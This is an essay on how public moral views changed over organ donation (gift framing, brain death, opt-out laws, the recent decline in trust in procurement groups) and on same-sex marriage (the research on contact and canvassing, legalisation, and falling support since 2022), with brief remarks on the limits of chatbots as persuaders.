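The law called a donated organ a gift, and so did the people who asked for it. Healy's *Last Best Gifts* (2006), a sociological study of blood and organ donation, describes how donation was publicly presented as a "sacred gift of life". Healy thinks this idea helped overcome public doubts about transplants. Reason's *How "the Gift of Life" Comes Up Short* quotes a review by Virginia Postrel, who explains that the idea comforted bereaved families by giving meaning to a death and justified what might otherwise have seemed like desecration.

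This is almost purely a reframing. Surgeons still cut open the body and removed its organs, but families could now see the operation as a last act of generosity by the person who had died. They could care about the body as much as before, and the gift was valuable partly because the body mattered so much.

For donation to be a gift, the donor must also have chosen it. HRSA found that 85% of Americans would donate a relative's organs if they knew the relative wanted it, but only 69% would if they did not know the relative's wishes.

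Healy does not think gift language works by itself. *Economists and Sociologists on Organs* (Slee, 2006) contrasts his view with that of the economists Gary Becker and Julio Elias, who argued that payment was necessary because altruism had failed to supply enough organs. Healy replies that people's willingness to give depends on organisations that provide reasons and opportunities to do so. The large differences in donation rates between regions and countries support this.

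It is harder to show that gift language caused the change in opinion. Transplants also became much more successful, especially after better anti-rejection drugs arrived in the early 1980s. An organ that saves a life is easier to describe as a gift than one that prolongs it by a few weeks. HRSA's surveys can't show how support grew because they began in 1993, when 94% of Americans already supported donation.

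The idea of the body as a gift also has drawbacks. The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey studied transplant wards for decades, and in *Spare Parts* (1992) they described a "tyranny of the gift". Gifts normally create a duty to give something back, but nobody can repay the gift of a heart. Some recipients felt overwhelmingly indebted, and some donors' families tried to stay close to the person who carried their relative's organ, one reason hospitals keep the two sides anonymous. *The Tyranny and the Terror of the Gift*, an essay by a researcher who has mapped the illegal organ trade, goes further and argues that the language of gifts conceals a demand for other people's organs.

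It also mattered who presented donation as a gift. Families heard about the "gift of life" from the nurses and doctors caring for their relative, and hospitals could point to living recipients. A chatbot could use the same words without having either advantage.

### What religious authorities decided

In 1956 Pius XII approved cornea donation, reasoning that a corpse deserves respect but no longer has rights. In 2000 John Paul II told an international congress of transplant specialists that donation could be a genuine act of love. He also accepted the irreversible loss of all brain activity as a sign of death, if doctors applied the criterion rigorously. Some Catholic philosophers still reject brain death, usually for Shewmon's reasons.

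Rabbis could permit organ donation under an existing principle, that the duty to save a life overrides nearly every other commandment, including those that protect the corpse. Removing an organ was therefore a tragic trade-off, but an easy one to resolve if the donor was dead. They have disagreed more about when death occurs. Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepted brain death in 1986, relying on sources that treat the end of breathing as the sign of death. Other leading Orthodox authorities maintained that a person with a beating heart is alive, so taking the heart would be murder.

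Muslim jurists reasoned similarly from the rule that necessity can permit what is otherwise forbidden. An academy of jurists representing Muslim states recognised brain death in 1986, and in 1988 it allowed transplants from the dead with consent but forbade the sale of organs. A second academy, which belongs to the Muslim World League, ruled in 1987 that doctors could switch off a brain-dead patient's life support but that death came only when the heartbeat and breathing stopped.

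In all three religions, then, authorities found it easier to permit cutting into a corpse than to agree on when a person is dead. They accepted that saving lives could outweigh keeping the body whole, but not that it could justify killing the donor.

### Japan after the Wada case

In August 1968 Time reported a "virtually worldwide consensus" on the new signs of death. That month, in Sapporo, the surgeon Juro Wada transplanted the heart of a young man who had nearly drowned into an 18-year-old, who lived for 83 days. Newspapers praised the operation at first, but other doctors then questioned whether the donor had been brain-dead and whether the patient had been ill enough to need a new heart. Prosecutors investigated Wada for murder and dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence.

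No surgeon in Japan transplanted another heart for three decades. A 1997 law allowed these transplants, but it treated brain-dead patients as dead only if they had agreed in writing to the diagnosis and to donation, and if their families did not object. One patient could therefore be legally dead and another in the same condition legally alive, depending on what they had signed. Children under 15 could not donate. Fewer than 100 brain-dead people became donors in the nearly 13 years before a 2009 amendment took effect. The amendment let families consent for relatives who had left no instructions, and it allowed children to donate. The number of brain-dead donors then rose, passing 100 a year in 2023. But Japan still has only one or two deceased donors per million people, compared with about 50 in the United States.

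The anthropologist Margaret Lock compared Japan and North America in *Twice Dead* (2002). She found many reasons for Japanese resistance to brain death, including a distrust of doctors that the Wada case had deepened, a view of death as a process that involves the family, and a reluctance to locate the person in the brain. But she rejected the idea that tradition had simply held Japan back. Japanese journalists, lawyers and doctors had argued about brain death in public for years, while in North America doctors and lawyers mostly settled it among themselves. Many of the North American intensive care doctors she interviewed believed brain-dead patients could not recover, but did not think of them as quite dead.

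Lock's comparison suggests that argument played a smaller part in the American change than it might seem. Americans accepted brain death without much debate, perhaps because they trusted doctors and had no early scandal. In Japan, public debate brought the objections into the open but delayed transplants that would have saved lives. The refusal to cut into a warm body with a beating heart also led surgeons there to rely on healthy living relatives for kidneys and parts of livers.

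### The sacred value moved to the market

In 1983 a Virginia doctor named Barry Jacobs proposed a business that would buy kidneys from poor people, many of them abroad, and sell them to patients. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. The act made it a crime to buy or sell a human organ and treated organs as gifts, according to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Preserving Dignity in Solid Organ Transplantation*. European countries have similar rules.

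Americans had therefore stopped treating the wholeness of the dead body as absolute, but they still refused to put a price on its parts. Healy argues, in the passage Reason quotes, that the success of the gift idea has made a market for organs harder to defend. A family that has thought of a kidney as a gift would be insulted to be billed for it. Life insurance brought money into a part of life that had excluded it, but transplantation became accepted without payment for organs.

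Blood donation also moved toward unpaid giving. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood was morally corrosive and attracted donors with hepatitis. The US government adopted a policy of voluntary donation in 1973. Healy considers the link between giving and safety weaker than Titmuss thought, because the spread of HIV in the early 1980s depended on how blood organisations behaved as well as whether they paid donors.

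People have tried to keep the language of giving where gift and exchange overlap. In *Custom, Contract, and Kidney Exchange*, Healy and Krawiec (2012) examine chains in which a stranger gives a kidney to one patient, whose relative then gives one to the next, and so on. They find that these chains fit neither the usual idea of a gift nor that of a market, which left their legal status unclear. Congress had declared in 2007 that simpler swaps did not break the ban on organ sales.

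A critic in The New Atlantis replies to the theologian Gilbert Meilaender, who accepts organ donation but rejects organ sales. The critic argues that Meilaender's beliefs about the sanctity of the body threaten to rule out donation too. If cutting up a body is wrong in itself, a generous motive does not obviously make it right.

The economists Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested how firmly people oppose paying organ donors. For *Sacred Values?* (2015) they surveyed more than 3,000 Americans and gave some of them information about the organ shortage and how payment might reduce it. Support for payment was 52% without this information and 71% with it. For *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019) they asked a representative sample to choose between systems that differed in who paid, how, and how many more transplants resulted. Many respondents favoured or opposed payment regardless of the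 number of transplants, but about a fifth would switch to supporting it if the gain was large enough. Respondents especially disliked systems in which patients paid donors directly, because they thought these unfair, and were more willing to accept payment by a public agency.

These results suggest at least two groups of opponents. Some reject payment regardless of how many lives it saves, the same insensitivity to quantity that Baron and Spranca found for protected values. Others object mainly to the rich buying what the poor can't afford, and a change in the rules can satisfy them. Both experiments measured opinions about policy, however, and people who support payment in a survey may not be willing to sell a kidney themselves.

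The refusal may be weakening. HRSA asked whether payment would make people more likely to donate their own organs after death. The share answering yes rose from 12% in 1993 to 25% in 2012 and 41% in 2025. The agency added a web version in 2019, and people may admit an interest in money more readily online than to an interviewer. But the share had already doubled in the telephone surveys.

### Consent by default

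Some countries don't ask for a gift, because their opt-out laws count everyone as a willing donor unless they refuse. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) made this one of the most famous examples of a nudge. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. The share who were willing to donate was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Official consent rates were 12% in Germany, which used opt-in, and over 99% in Austria, which used opt-out.

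The European figures count everyone who did nothing as having consented. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donation and found a much smaller difference, estimating that opt-out raised it by about 16%. Comparisons between countries can mislead, though, because countries with opt-out laws may also have better transplant services. *Kieran Healy On The Irrelevance of Law (and Motives)* (2010) discusses a study of such laws in which Healy concluded that organisation and investment mattered more than the legal default.

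A better test is to follow the same country before and after it switches. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), whose title gives the result. England and the Netherlands switched in 2020, and Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, compared their records from 2017–19 with those from 2022–25, leaving out the worst of the pandemic:

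| | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Overall consent rate, 2017–19 | 37% | 34% |
| Overall consent rate, 2022–25 | 36% | 36% |
| Families agreeing when asked, 2019 | 68% | 42% |
| Families agreeing when asked, 2025 | 57% | 56% |
| Difference in overall consent | Statistically significant fall | Could be chance |

Dutch families seem to have become much more willing to donate a relative's organs, but hospitals now ask fewer of them because many people have registered a refusal. Among potential donors with a known status, the share who had refused rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. The government had written to every adult, and many who had never decided said no.

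The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. Jansen and colleagues do not blame the law for this fall, which also followed the pandemic and a collapse in public satisfaction with the health service. But the law did not produce the increase its supporters wanted. In both countries, families refused donation more than half the time when the only evidence of consent was that their relative had not objected.

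Default enrollment works for pensions because a worker who does nothing is enrolled without anyone else being asked. In organ donation, a nurse still has to ask a grieving family, who usually want to know what their relative wanted and can infer very little from a failure to opt out. An English working group has advised staff not to bring up the law with families because it could provoke resistance. HRSA found signs of the same reaction among Americans, with 24% of registered donors saying they would opt out if the United States adopted an opt-out system. Although some may have misunderstood the question, others were probably willing to donate but didn't want the state to assume their consent.

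The opt-out default is easy to resist if people know about it, as Saghai's definition of a nudge requires. Dutch adults received letters, and 31% refused. In England only 4% have opted out, and many families poorly understood how donation works, so it is hard to tell whether the rest consent or are uninformed.

### The loss of trust since 2025

The American system depends on about 55 nonprofit organisations that approach families and arrange organ recovery. In July 2025 The New York Times described cases in which such groups had begun preparing to take organs from patients who still showed signs of life. Withdrawals from the national donor registry then rose by 700%, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists*. Donate Life California's *Message from our CEO* reported that more than 2,500 people removed themselves within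 days in California alone.

The best-known case dates from 2021. Officials accuse the predecessor of Network for Hope, a Kentucky group, of pressing a hospital to go ahead with a donation although the patient was waking up from a drug overdose. Doctors called off the surgery, and he survived. ABC News' *US moves to shut a Kentucky organ donation group, citing safety failures* (2026) reports that the federal government began shutting Network for Hope down in August 2026 and that the group plans to appeal. The plan was to withdraw life support and then recover the organs, so the dispute was not about brain death. People had an older fear, that doctors might give up on a patient because someone else wanted the organs. Even before the Times articles, 16% of the willing but unregistered Americans in the HRSA survey gave such a fear as their reason for not signing up.

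Refusals can also be missed, and organs taken against a person's wishes are not a gift. KFF Health News reported on a Virginia woman, Raven Kinser, whose parents say she chose not to be a donor when she applied for a driving licence in 2024. The local procurement group consulted a registry that did not show her refusal.

Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports that deceased kidney donors fell from 15,937 in 2024 to 15,274 in 2025, a drop of about 4% and the first in more than a decade. People leaving the donor registries can't directly explain much of the drop. AOPO, the trade association for organ procurement groups, puts the departures in the tens of thousands, out of roughly 170 million registered donors, and very few people each year die in a way that makes donation possible. If mistrust caused the drop, it probably did so mostly by leading families to refuse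 at the bedside. Procurement groups may also have become more cautious. The decline began in June, before the Times articles, though Axios notes that a critical Senate investigation came out that month.

The damage was also uneven. Arizona had a record 421 deceased donors in 2025, and 224,416 people there registered for the first time, according to the Donor Network of Arizona's *Arizona Organ Donors Set New Lifesaving Records in 2025* (2026). Nationally, surgeons performed a record number of transplants.

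Healy warned in 2006 that the practical demands of finding bodies and recovering organs were in tension with the idea of a sacred gift, and that this tension mattered more in many ways than the threat of a market. Describing donation as a gift had persuaded families to accept the operation, but they still had to believe that description. Kentucky now requires procurement groups to let anyone, including a relative, pause a donation if they doubt that it should go ahead. Living donors, who can speak for themselves, gave 6,521 kidneys in 2025, up slightly from 6,419.

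## Same-sex marriage to 2022: contact, conversation and law

Unlike the surveys on organ donation, polls on same-sex marriage began while most Americans were still opposed, so they recorded the rise in support. In 1996, 27% of Americans wanted the law to recognise such marriages, according to Gallup's *Same-Sex Marriage Support Inches Up to New High of 71%* (2022). Supporters first became a majority in 2011. Support peaked at 71% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

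In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared 483 attitude questions that the General Social Survey has asked repeatedly since 1972. On the median question, opinion moved about 5 points between the first survey and the last. The largest change was in support for same-sex marriage, which rose by more than 47 points between 1988 and 2016.

Many opponents objected categorically. In 2006 the survey asked whether sex between two adults of the same sex was wrong. Of those who answered "always wrong", 13% supported same-sex marriage, compared with 41% of those who answered "almost always wrong". The two answers differ only in whether they allow exceptions, and refusing all exceptions is typical of a protected value.

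### People who changed their minds

Younger generations were more accepting, so support for same-sex marriage rose as they replaced older ones. But Rosenfeld cites an estimate by the sociologist Dawn Baunach that this replacement accounted for less than half of the change. From 1973 to about 1990, Americans of every generation grew more hostile to gay sex. Then, around 1992, people in their twenties, forties and sixties all started to become less hostile. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993, much too fast for deaths and births to explain.

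Rosenfeld suggests that Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign contributed. Clinton promised to let gay people serve in the military, and in a televised speech he named them among the groups that politicians had wrongly treated as outsiders. The timing fits, but that doesn't prove the campaign was the cause. As president, Clinton signed a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages.

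The clearest evidence that individuals changed their minds comes from interviewing the same people repeatedly. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) used a panel of 1,378 adults who answered the same question in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Their support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points, although the panel became slightly more conservative and more Republican over those years.

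Lasting change of this kind is rare. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people were asked three times over four years. If someone's view is settled and a new answer in the second interview is only a passing mood or a slip, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If the person has really changed, the new answer should persist. For example, 257 people changed their answer about abortion after rape between the first two interviews. Chance alone would have led about 129 of them to repeat the new answer, and 147 did. The difference suggests that about 18 of the 2,259 people changed their minds lastingly.

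Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions. Less than 1% of people made a lasting change on most of the questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, which Kiley and Vaisey call perhaps the most striking pattern in their results. Support for legal marijuana also rose steeply in those years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that gay rights differed because the issue was so prominent and political leaders' views were shifting too. Same-sex marriage is therefore an exceptional case to cite as evidence of how readily people revise their moral views.

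### Knowing a gay person

In 1985, 23% of Americans told Newsweek pollsters that they had a gay friend or acquaintance. By 2008, the figure was 67%. Rosenfeld attributes the rise to gay people coming out, which they did partly because the AIDS epidemic forced gay men to organise politically and raise money, which was hard to do in secret.

The idea that contact reduces prejudice long predates this change. The psychologist Gordon Allport set it out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), arguing that contact should work best when the groups meet as equals, share goals, cooperate, and have the support of authorities or custom. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces prejudice, even where Allport's conditions are missing. The effect usually extended to the whole group as well as the people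 met.

But only 5% of those studies assigned contact at random. In the rest, tolerant people may simply have sought out more contact. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) covered only the 27 experiments it found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of these, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. However, the larger experiments found smaller effects, which suggests that researchers had left disappointing small studies unpublished. In the three experiments whose researchers had committed to an analysis in advance, the average effect was only 0.016 standard deviations.

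Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reviewed more of these experiments. Across the 41 that researchers had registered in advance, with nearly 40,000 participants, the average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Contact did more to improve attitudes toward the people participants met than toward those people's group as a whole. Effects were no larger when contact satisfied all four of Allport's conditions.

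These experiments are an imperfect guide to the effect of having a gay friend. Only three of the 27 concerned gay or transgender people, and Lowe's list of the divisions studied omits sexual orientation. The median contact in Lowe's set lasted an hour, while people may know a gay brother or colleague for decades. They have often come to like the person before they learn that he is gay. Lee and Mutz cite research suggesting that contact works particularly well in that order, which is seldom possible with race.

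The effect of real friendships on opinion is hard to study because gay people choose whom to tell. Lewis, in *Personal Relationships and Support for Gay Rights*, points out that they are more likely to come out to people with positive attitudes, and that earlier research had not adequately allowed for this. Someone who supports same-sex marriage and has three gay friends may have supported it before any of them came out.

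DellaPosta (2018), in *Gay Acquaintanceship and Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, tried to avoid the problem by using interviews from 2006, 2008 and 2010. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 45% to 61% among people who had a gay acquaintance at the start and fell from 22% to 18% among those who had none, as Penn State's *People With Gay and Lesbian Acquaintances Tend to Support Same-sex Marriage* reports. DellaPosta also compared people who were similar in 2006, including in their views on gay people, and still found that those with a gay acquaintance changed more. The effect was at least as large among people who were unlikely to know anyone gay. Close friendship changed people's views no more than acquaintance did.

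Lee and Mutz compared people with themselves at an earlier date, which rules out explanations based on stable traits such as upbringing. When people who had reported no gay friends or relatives later reported one, their probability of supporting full marriage rights rose by about 20 percentage points. This method can't exclude that people changed their opinion first and learned afterwards that a friend or relative was gay. In a further analysis that allowed for influence in both directions, contact still seemed to matter.

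Even so, new contact explains little of the total rise in support. The share of the panel with a gay friend or relative rose by only 7 points, from 64% to 71%. If each new contact raised support by 20 points, that would account for about 1.5 points of the 13-point average rise. Lee and Mutz also found that people became more supportive as they attended church less, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education. All these factors together accounted for only about 30% of the rise.

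That calculation probably understates the role of contact, because it counts only people who gained a gay friend or relative during the study. DellaPosta's results suggest that the views of people who already knew someone gay continued to change for years afterwards. Rosenfeld noticed a similar delay in the national figures. Half of Americans had a gay friend or acquaintance by about 1995, but support for same-sex marriage did not reach half until about 2012.

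In a 2013 Pew poll, about a third of the people who had changed their minds on same-sex marriage credited knowing someone gay, according to The Society Pages' *same sex different attitudes*. About a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about the issue more. These answers are consistent with the panel studies, though people often misjudge why their opinions changed.

Contact seems to matter less to people whose objection is religious. *My Friend is Gay, But…* found that having a gay friend was associated with a much smaller difference in views among evangelical Christians than among non-evangelicals. In 2022, Gallup found that 40% of Americans who attend church weekly supported same-sex marriage. That figure had hardly changed since 2016, though most of them presumably knew someone gay by then.

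### A retracted study and the experiments that followed

In November 2008 Californians voted to ban same-sex marriage. The Los Angeles LGBT Center then began sending volunteers to talk with voters in neighbourhoods that had supported the ban. The volunteers asked people about their lives and marriages, and many gay volunteers told their own stories.

*When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), published in the journal Science, reported a randomised trial of this method in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers had spoken with 972 voters. Both groups supposedly produced large effects at first, but the straight canvassers' effects faded while the gay canvassers' lasted at least nine months. The paper also reported that other members of the voters' households had changed their minds. The abstract, part of which the economist Chris Blattman reprinted, raised the prospect of a "cascade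 of opinion change".

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists, wanted to run a similar study but got far fewer people to answer their surveys. They contacted the survey company that Michael LaCour, a graduate student, had supposedly used, and it had no record of the project. They and Peter Aronow also showed that LaCour's first round of data closely matched an older national survey. Donald Green, the senior author, had not collected the data. He asked Science to retract the paper, which it did in May 2015. LaCour admitted to false statements about the study's funding and payments to participants but stood by the results. Volunteers had knocked on doors, but there was no credible evidence that they had changed anyone's mind.

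Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own experiment, published as *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. They wrote to some 68,000 registered voters, and 1,825 filled in what looked like an unrelated online survey. Canvassers then visited the respondents at home and reached 501 of them. They talked about transgender people at some homes, chosen at random, and about recycling at the others, which let Broockman and Kalla compare people who had all been willing to open the door.

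The conversation about transgender people took about ten minutes and followed a set order:

1. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion of the law and did not criticise the answer.
2. The canvasser showed a short video with arguments from both sides.
3. The canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and often told a similar story.
4. The canvasser invited the voter to see how that experience might resemble a transgender person's, and asked again about the law.

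In follow-up surveys, the voters who had discussed transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who had discussed recycling. The difference lasted for the full three months of surveys and was larger than the rise in Americans' warmth towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. Support for the antidiscrimination law also rose, and the increase persisted after voters were exposed to opponents' arguments. Canvassers who were not transgender were effective too, so voters did not need to meet a transgender person for their views to change.

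Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places. The first was about immigrants living in the United States illegally. Canvassers gave some voters arguments for including these immigrants in public services. With others, they made the same arguments but also exchanged stories and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. By Lowe's conversion, that is like raising the share of people who answer yes to a question from 50% to 54%. The other two experiments returned to attitudes toward transgender people and found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

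The canvassers had listened, told stories and asked voters to recall their own, so it was still unclear which of these had reduced prejudice. Kalla and Broockman tested these techniques separately in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, published online in 2021. Hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group reliably reduced prejudice. Asking voters to remember a time when others had treated them badly did not seem to reduce it further, although the Miami canvassers had considered this central.

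None of these experiments tested whether such conversations changed views on same-sex marriage, as LaCour's paper claimed they did. They also reached only people who answered a survey and then opened the door. A four-point effect among such people is useful to a campaign, but volunteers could not have talked with enough voters to produce much of a 44-point rise. The experiments also complicate the premise that AI can supply the influence behind past moral change, because a chatbot can produce any number of arguments, but arguments alone had no effect here. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to exchange, though it could pass on other people's stories, as some canvassers did.

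### From benefits to commitment

Campaigners for same-sex marriage at first talked mainly about equal rights and the legal benefits of marriage, such as hospital visits, inheritance and health insurance. Gay men had learned during the AIDS epidemic that they needed these benefits. But by Rosenfeld's count, the campaign had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row by 2008.

Groups such as Freedom to Marry then studied undecided voters. These voters tended to say that couples like themselves married for love and commitment, but when asked why gay couples wanted to marry, many talked about rights and benefits or didn't know. So campaigners changed their message to say that gay couples wanted to marry for the same reasons as everyone else. Their advertisements often showed parents or grandparents explaining how they had changed their minds.

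Tetlock's experiments suggest why the first message may have failed. To someone who holds marriage sacred, a request to change it for the sake of insurance and inheritance can sound like a taboo trade-off. The new message presented marriage as sacred and gay couples as people who honoured it. People could then accept the change by applying a value they already held, as they could when an organ was described as a gift.

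In November 2012 the campaign won all four state votes on same-sex marriage, including one in Maine, where voters had rejected it three years earlier. These wins are weaker evidence for the message than they appear, because national support rose over the same three years, the campaigns were better organised and funded than before, and more voters turn out in a presidential election. The groups tested their advertisements beforehand, but such tests mostly measure immediate reactions.

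Massachusetts offers some evidence from before the change in strategy. Its highest court ordered the state to allow same-sex marriage in 2003, and opponents, backed by the governor and the Catholic Church, tried to reverse the decision by amending the state constitution. Supporters introduced legislators, some of whom had never spoken with an openly gay person, to married gay couples from their districts. The amendment failed in 2007. Rosenfeld credits the emphasis on love and commitment, but the legislators encountered that message together with personal contact, so it is impossible to tell which persuaded them.

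Money does not explain the campaign's success. In the early 1990s the main national groups opposing gay rights raised more than ten times as much as the main groups supporting them, and in 2010 they still raised about three times as much. These figures give little support to the worry that moral change is engineered from above, though they leave out the influence of television, universities and employers.

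### What legalisation changed

In 2008 Gerald Rosenberg argued in a new edition of *The Hollow Hope* that courts could not bring about change on same-sex marriage. Seven years later, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the U.S. Supreme Court required every state to allow it. Unlike *Loving*, the ruling came when most Americans already agreed with it, as support for same-sex marriage had just reached 60%.

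Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied how the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage affected opinion in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*. In an experiment before the ruling, they told some participants that a decision in favour was likely. These participants came to think that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and became more supportive themselves. Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months before and after the ruling. After it, people thought that public support was higher, but their own views did not change.

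This can still affect conduct, because people often adjust what they say and do to what they think others accept. An employer who privately disapproves may stop making jokes about gay staff. The same pressure can also keep opponents quiet, which makes agreement look wider than it is.

Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found larger effects in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*. They used about a million responses, collected over 12 years, from people who visited a website to test their own attitudes. The visitors stated their feelings about gay people and took an implicit test, which estimates bias from how quickly someone pairs groups with good or bad words. Stated and implicit bias were already falling before a state legalised same-sex marriage, and they fell faster afterwards. But in the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme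 Court required them to, bias rose after the ruling.

That looks like a backlash against a decision imposed from outside, but these states were also more conservative and more religious, and the country entered a bitter presidential campaign just after the ruling. The website's visitors were volunteers, and those in 2016 may have differed from those in 2010. According to *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, which draws on the same website, implicit bias against gay people fell by 65% in the United States between 2007 and 2020, and political events disrupted such trends only temporarily. Any backlash in the 15 states did not stop the national decline.

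Lee and Mutz found that panel members in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage did not move further towards supporting it than those elsewhere. This agrees with Tankard and Paluck's result, and suggests that the faster decline Ofosu and colleagues observed could have had other causes. States tended to legalise same-sex marriage when opinion was already moving quickly. Legalisation may also have worked slowly, by giving people married gay neighbours, and no study that ends in 2016 could show much of that effect.

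### The traditional view of marriage

Some people who know and like gay people still believe that marriage can only unite a man and a woman. The philosophers Sherif Girgis, Ryan Anderson and Robert George give the best-known secular defence of this belief in *What Is Marriage?* (2012). They think marriage is a union of whole persons, bodies included, and that two bodies truly unite only in the kind of act that can produce children. On this view, marriage is by its nature suited to family life, which explains why spouses promise to be faithful and stay together for life, and why the state registers marriages but not other friendships.

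They contrast this with the view that marriage is essentially a deep emotional bond. If it were, they argue, nothing in its nature would limit it to two people or require it to be exclusive or permanent. Many traditionalists add that heterosexual couples had weakened marriage through easy divorce and by separating it from having children, long before gay couples sought to marry. They therefore see same-sex marriage as the result of an earlier mistake.

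Infertile couples pose the most obvious difficulty, because nobody denies that they can marry. Girgis, Anderson and George reply that such couples still perform the same kind of act, whether or not it leads to conception. Critics find it arbitrary to call an act directed at reproduction when the couple know they cannot conceive. They also point out that many gay couples raise children, who benefit from having married parents, and that two people can have good reasons to promise lifelong fidelity whether or not they can perform that kind of act together.

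Traditionalists also reject the comparison with bans on interracial marriage. They argue that those bans added a racial condition to an institution that has nothing to do with race, whereas the difference between the sexes is part of what marriage is. Supporters of same-sex marriage reply that Judge Bazile also believed he was defending the natural order. His example shows that such a conviction can be mistaken, but supporters still have to answer the argument about the nature of marriage on its merits.

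Someone who holds this view can accept all the evidence about contact and conversation and still deny that it shows moral progress. Meeting gay people can refute the belief that they are dangerous or incapable of lasting love. That belief was common, and people who gave it up were clearly correcting an error. But the considered traditional view does not depend on it, and sympathy for a couple does not settle what marriage is. A supporter of same-sex marriage can reply that contact provides relevant evidence here too, because people who know married gay couples can see those couples doing most of what they value in marriage.

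In his majority opinion in *Obergefell*, Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged that many opponents had reached their position from "decent and honorable religious or philosophical premises". Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that supporters had been winning by persuading their fellow citizens, and that by ending the debate the Court would make the change harder for many people to accept. Couples in the states that still barred same-sex marriage could answer that they should not have to wait for their neighbours' consent. National support rose another 11 percentage points over the next seven years.

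## Falling acceptance of gay people in the United States since 2020

Acceptance of gay people stopped rising in 2022. Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage was 71% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69% in 2024, 68% in 2025 and 65% in May 2026. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was 62% in 2026.

Most of the change happened among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support among independents fell by 6 points to 67%, while Democrats stayed at 87%. On the moral question, acceptance fell by 21 points among Republicans and 8 among independents, with no meaningful change among Democrats.

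The 2026 poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points. If the 2022 poll had the same margin, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 6 points, so the overall fall is only slightly larger than chance could explain. The fall among Republicans is three times as large, too large to be chance even in a group of a few hundred people. The year-by-year results from Gallup (2026) also include earlier dips, from 42% in 2004 to 37% in 2005 and from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008. Support recovered both times and then reached new highs. The present decline has lasted longer than either dip, but support could still recover again.

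PRRI, a research group that studies religion and politics, also found a decline in overall support for same-sex marriage, but its results for Republicans differ from Gallup's. *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), PRRI's report on more than 22,000 online interviews, puts overall support at 65% in 2025, down from 69% in 2022. It puts Republican support at 49%, up from 34% in 2015, whereas Gallup has Republicans back at about their 2015 level. Gallup interviews by telephone and words its question differently, but neither difference obviously explains a 12-point gap. On a related question, PRRI did find a decline among Republicans, whose support for laws against discrimination fell from 66% in 2022 to 56% in 2025.

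Neither pollster follows the same people over time, so the polls can't show whether Republicans who had come to accept same-sex marriage changed their minds again or some of them stopped calling themselves Republicans.

PRRI and Gallup also differ on the age gap. In PRRI's surveys, support among people under 30 slipped from 71% in 2015 to 67% in 2025, while support among people aged 65 and over rose from 41% to 61%. The gap shrank from 30 points to 6, so the replacement of older generations by younger ones can hardly raise support any further. Gallup still finds a wide gap, with 78% support among people aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those aged 55 and over.

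### What 2.5 million volunteers recorded

The largest body of data comes from Project Implicit, a website where people test their own biases. Bias against gay people fell steeply among its visitors until 2020. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024. According to its abstract, the declines in bias had "stalled or reversed".

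The explicit measure is a single question, on which respondents rate their preference from −3 (strongly prefer gay people) to +3 (strongly prefer straight people), with 0 for no preference. The implicit test measures how much faster or slower they sort words and images when "straight" shares a key with "good" and "gay" with "bad" than when the pairs are swapped. The score is the difference in average speed divided by how much the person's speed varies overall. A positive score means the person sorted faster when "straight" was paired with "good". Psychologists dispute how much the score reveals about any one person, but averages over large groups are more reliable.

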